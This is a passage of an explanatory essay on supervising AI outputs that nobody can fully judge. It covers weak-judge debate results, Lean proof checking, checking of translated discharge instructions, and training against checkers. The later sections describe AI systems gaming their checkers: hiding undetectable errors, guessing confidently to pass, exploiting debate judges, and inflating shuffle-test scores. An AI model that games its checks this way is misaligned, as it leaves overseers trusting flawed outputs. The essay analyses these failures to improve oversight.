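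AI judges had mixed results. Without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while the much smaller Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. In most other cases the change was not significant. These results matter because developers would often like to use a weaker, trusted model as the supervisor, which is cheaper than a person. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but success rates in all four fell as the supervised system grew stronger.

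These experiments used questions with known answers. Where there is no answer key, a supervisor also has to know how good the checks are. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) offers mathematical guarantees for a person who questions a language model, but they depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Both rates must be supplied for each application. A hospital with bilingual staff can estimate both for translation. Without bilingual staff, it could perhaps measure how carefully physicians follow instructions, but not how many mistranslations get past the check.

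### Why mathematics has a better checker

Some mathematical proofs can be checked without an expert reading the argument. In 2026, AI systems wrote many new proofs, many of them with code for a proof checker such as Lean. The checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. A confident tone or an attempt to deceive cannot get an invalid proof accepted unless the checker has a bug. People can therefore rely on a proof that is too long for anyone to read.

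They still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. Suppose a mathematician wants a theorem about every even number above 2, but the code refers to every even prime above 2. No such primes exist, so any claim about them is trivially true and the checker will accept a proof of it. Small conventions can cause trouble too. When Lean subtracts 5 from 3 using the natural numbers, the answer is 0, because those numbers don't include negatives.

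Checking that a theorem's Lean statement matches the English one means checking a translation, so it takes someone who can read both mathematical English and Lean. A mathematician who can't read Lean is like a monolingual user of machine translation. But the statement may be only a few lines long even if the proof runs to thousands, so people have much less to read when Lean checks the proof.

A translated discharge page has no comparable checker because no fixed rules determine when two sentences in different languages mean the same thing. For example, the meaning of "hold your warfarin" depends on how people in hospitals use the word "hold". A program can confirm that both texts contain "5 mg", but not that the dose still belongs to the right medicine or that the patient is still supposed to take it.

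A hospital could partly solve this problem by writing common instructions in a formal notation. A physician would choose "stop", "warfarin" and "today" from menus, and software would insert them into a sentence that professionals had already translated. This could guarantee that the software used the right sentence. A bilingual person would still have to approve each sentence once, and the physician would still have to choose correctly between "stop" and "continue". The menus would not cover unusual instructions.

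### What carries over to other AI outputs

Translation is a reasonable model for other work that looks finished to someone who can't judge it. A business owner can tell whether an AI-drafted contract reads like a contract, but not whether a clause removes an important right. As with translation, the owner would learn more from a plain-language account of what each clause does than from a quality score, and a lawyer would need to audit some of the contracts that pass an automated check.

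The numbers for machine translation do not carry over to other kinds of output. An LLM judge that catches most severe errors in translations might catch far fewer in contracts. The available checks also differ. A manager who can't program can still have software run tests on AI-written code, and a forecast can eventually be compared with what happened, but there may be no way to test a 20-year plan until it is too late to change it.

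The difference is greatest when developers train a system against its checkers. Suppose a system makes 100 serious errors in 10,000 outputs, and a checker catches 80 of them. The developers then reward the system for outputs that the checker passes. If the system learns to avoid only the errors that the checker can detect, 20 errors remain and the checker catches none. The outputs have improved, but the checker's recall has fallen from 80% to zero. Training could also make the hidden errors more common. If a confident guess passes more often than an admission of uncertainty, the system will learn to guess, and errors might rise from 20 to 60 with the checker flagging none of them.

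Tuning translation software to quality scores is a mild version of this problem, and researchers have seen stronger ones. Canavan and colleagues cite work in which training on human feedback made models more convincing to people but not more accurate. Results for debate are mixed. Carro and colleagues cite one study in which training through debate improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses, and another in which debate training led to less of this exploitation than a standard method did.

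The shuffle test would also be vulnerable if developers used it to train translators, which Paradise and colleagues suggest might be useful. A translator could learn which whale calls usually open and close an exchange and translate them as greetings and farewells. Its output would then make more sense in the original order, so its score would rise even if whales never greet each other. A proof checker is much harder to exploit because it rejects a false step however often the system tries it, though training could still reward a system for misstating the theorem.

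Developers can keep one check out of training and use it only to measure the result. In translation, that check could be a bilingual reviewer. For a language with no reviewer, developers could test the same system on languages that people can read, as Paradise and colleagues did. Good results there would be evidence about the unreadable language only if the system made similar kinds of errors in it, and nobody could confirm that without reading the language.
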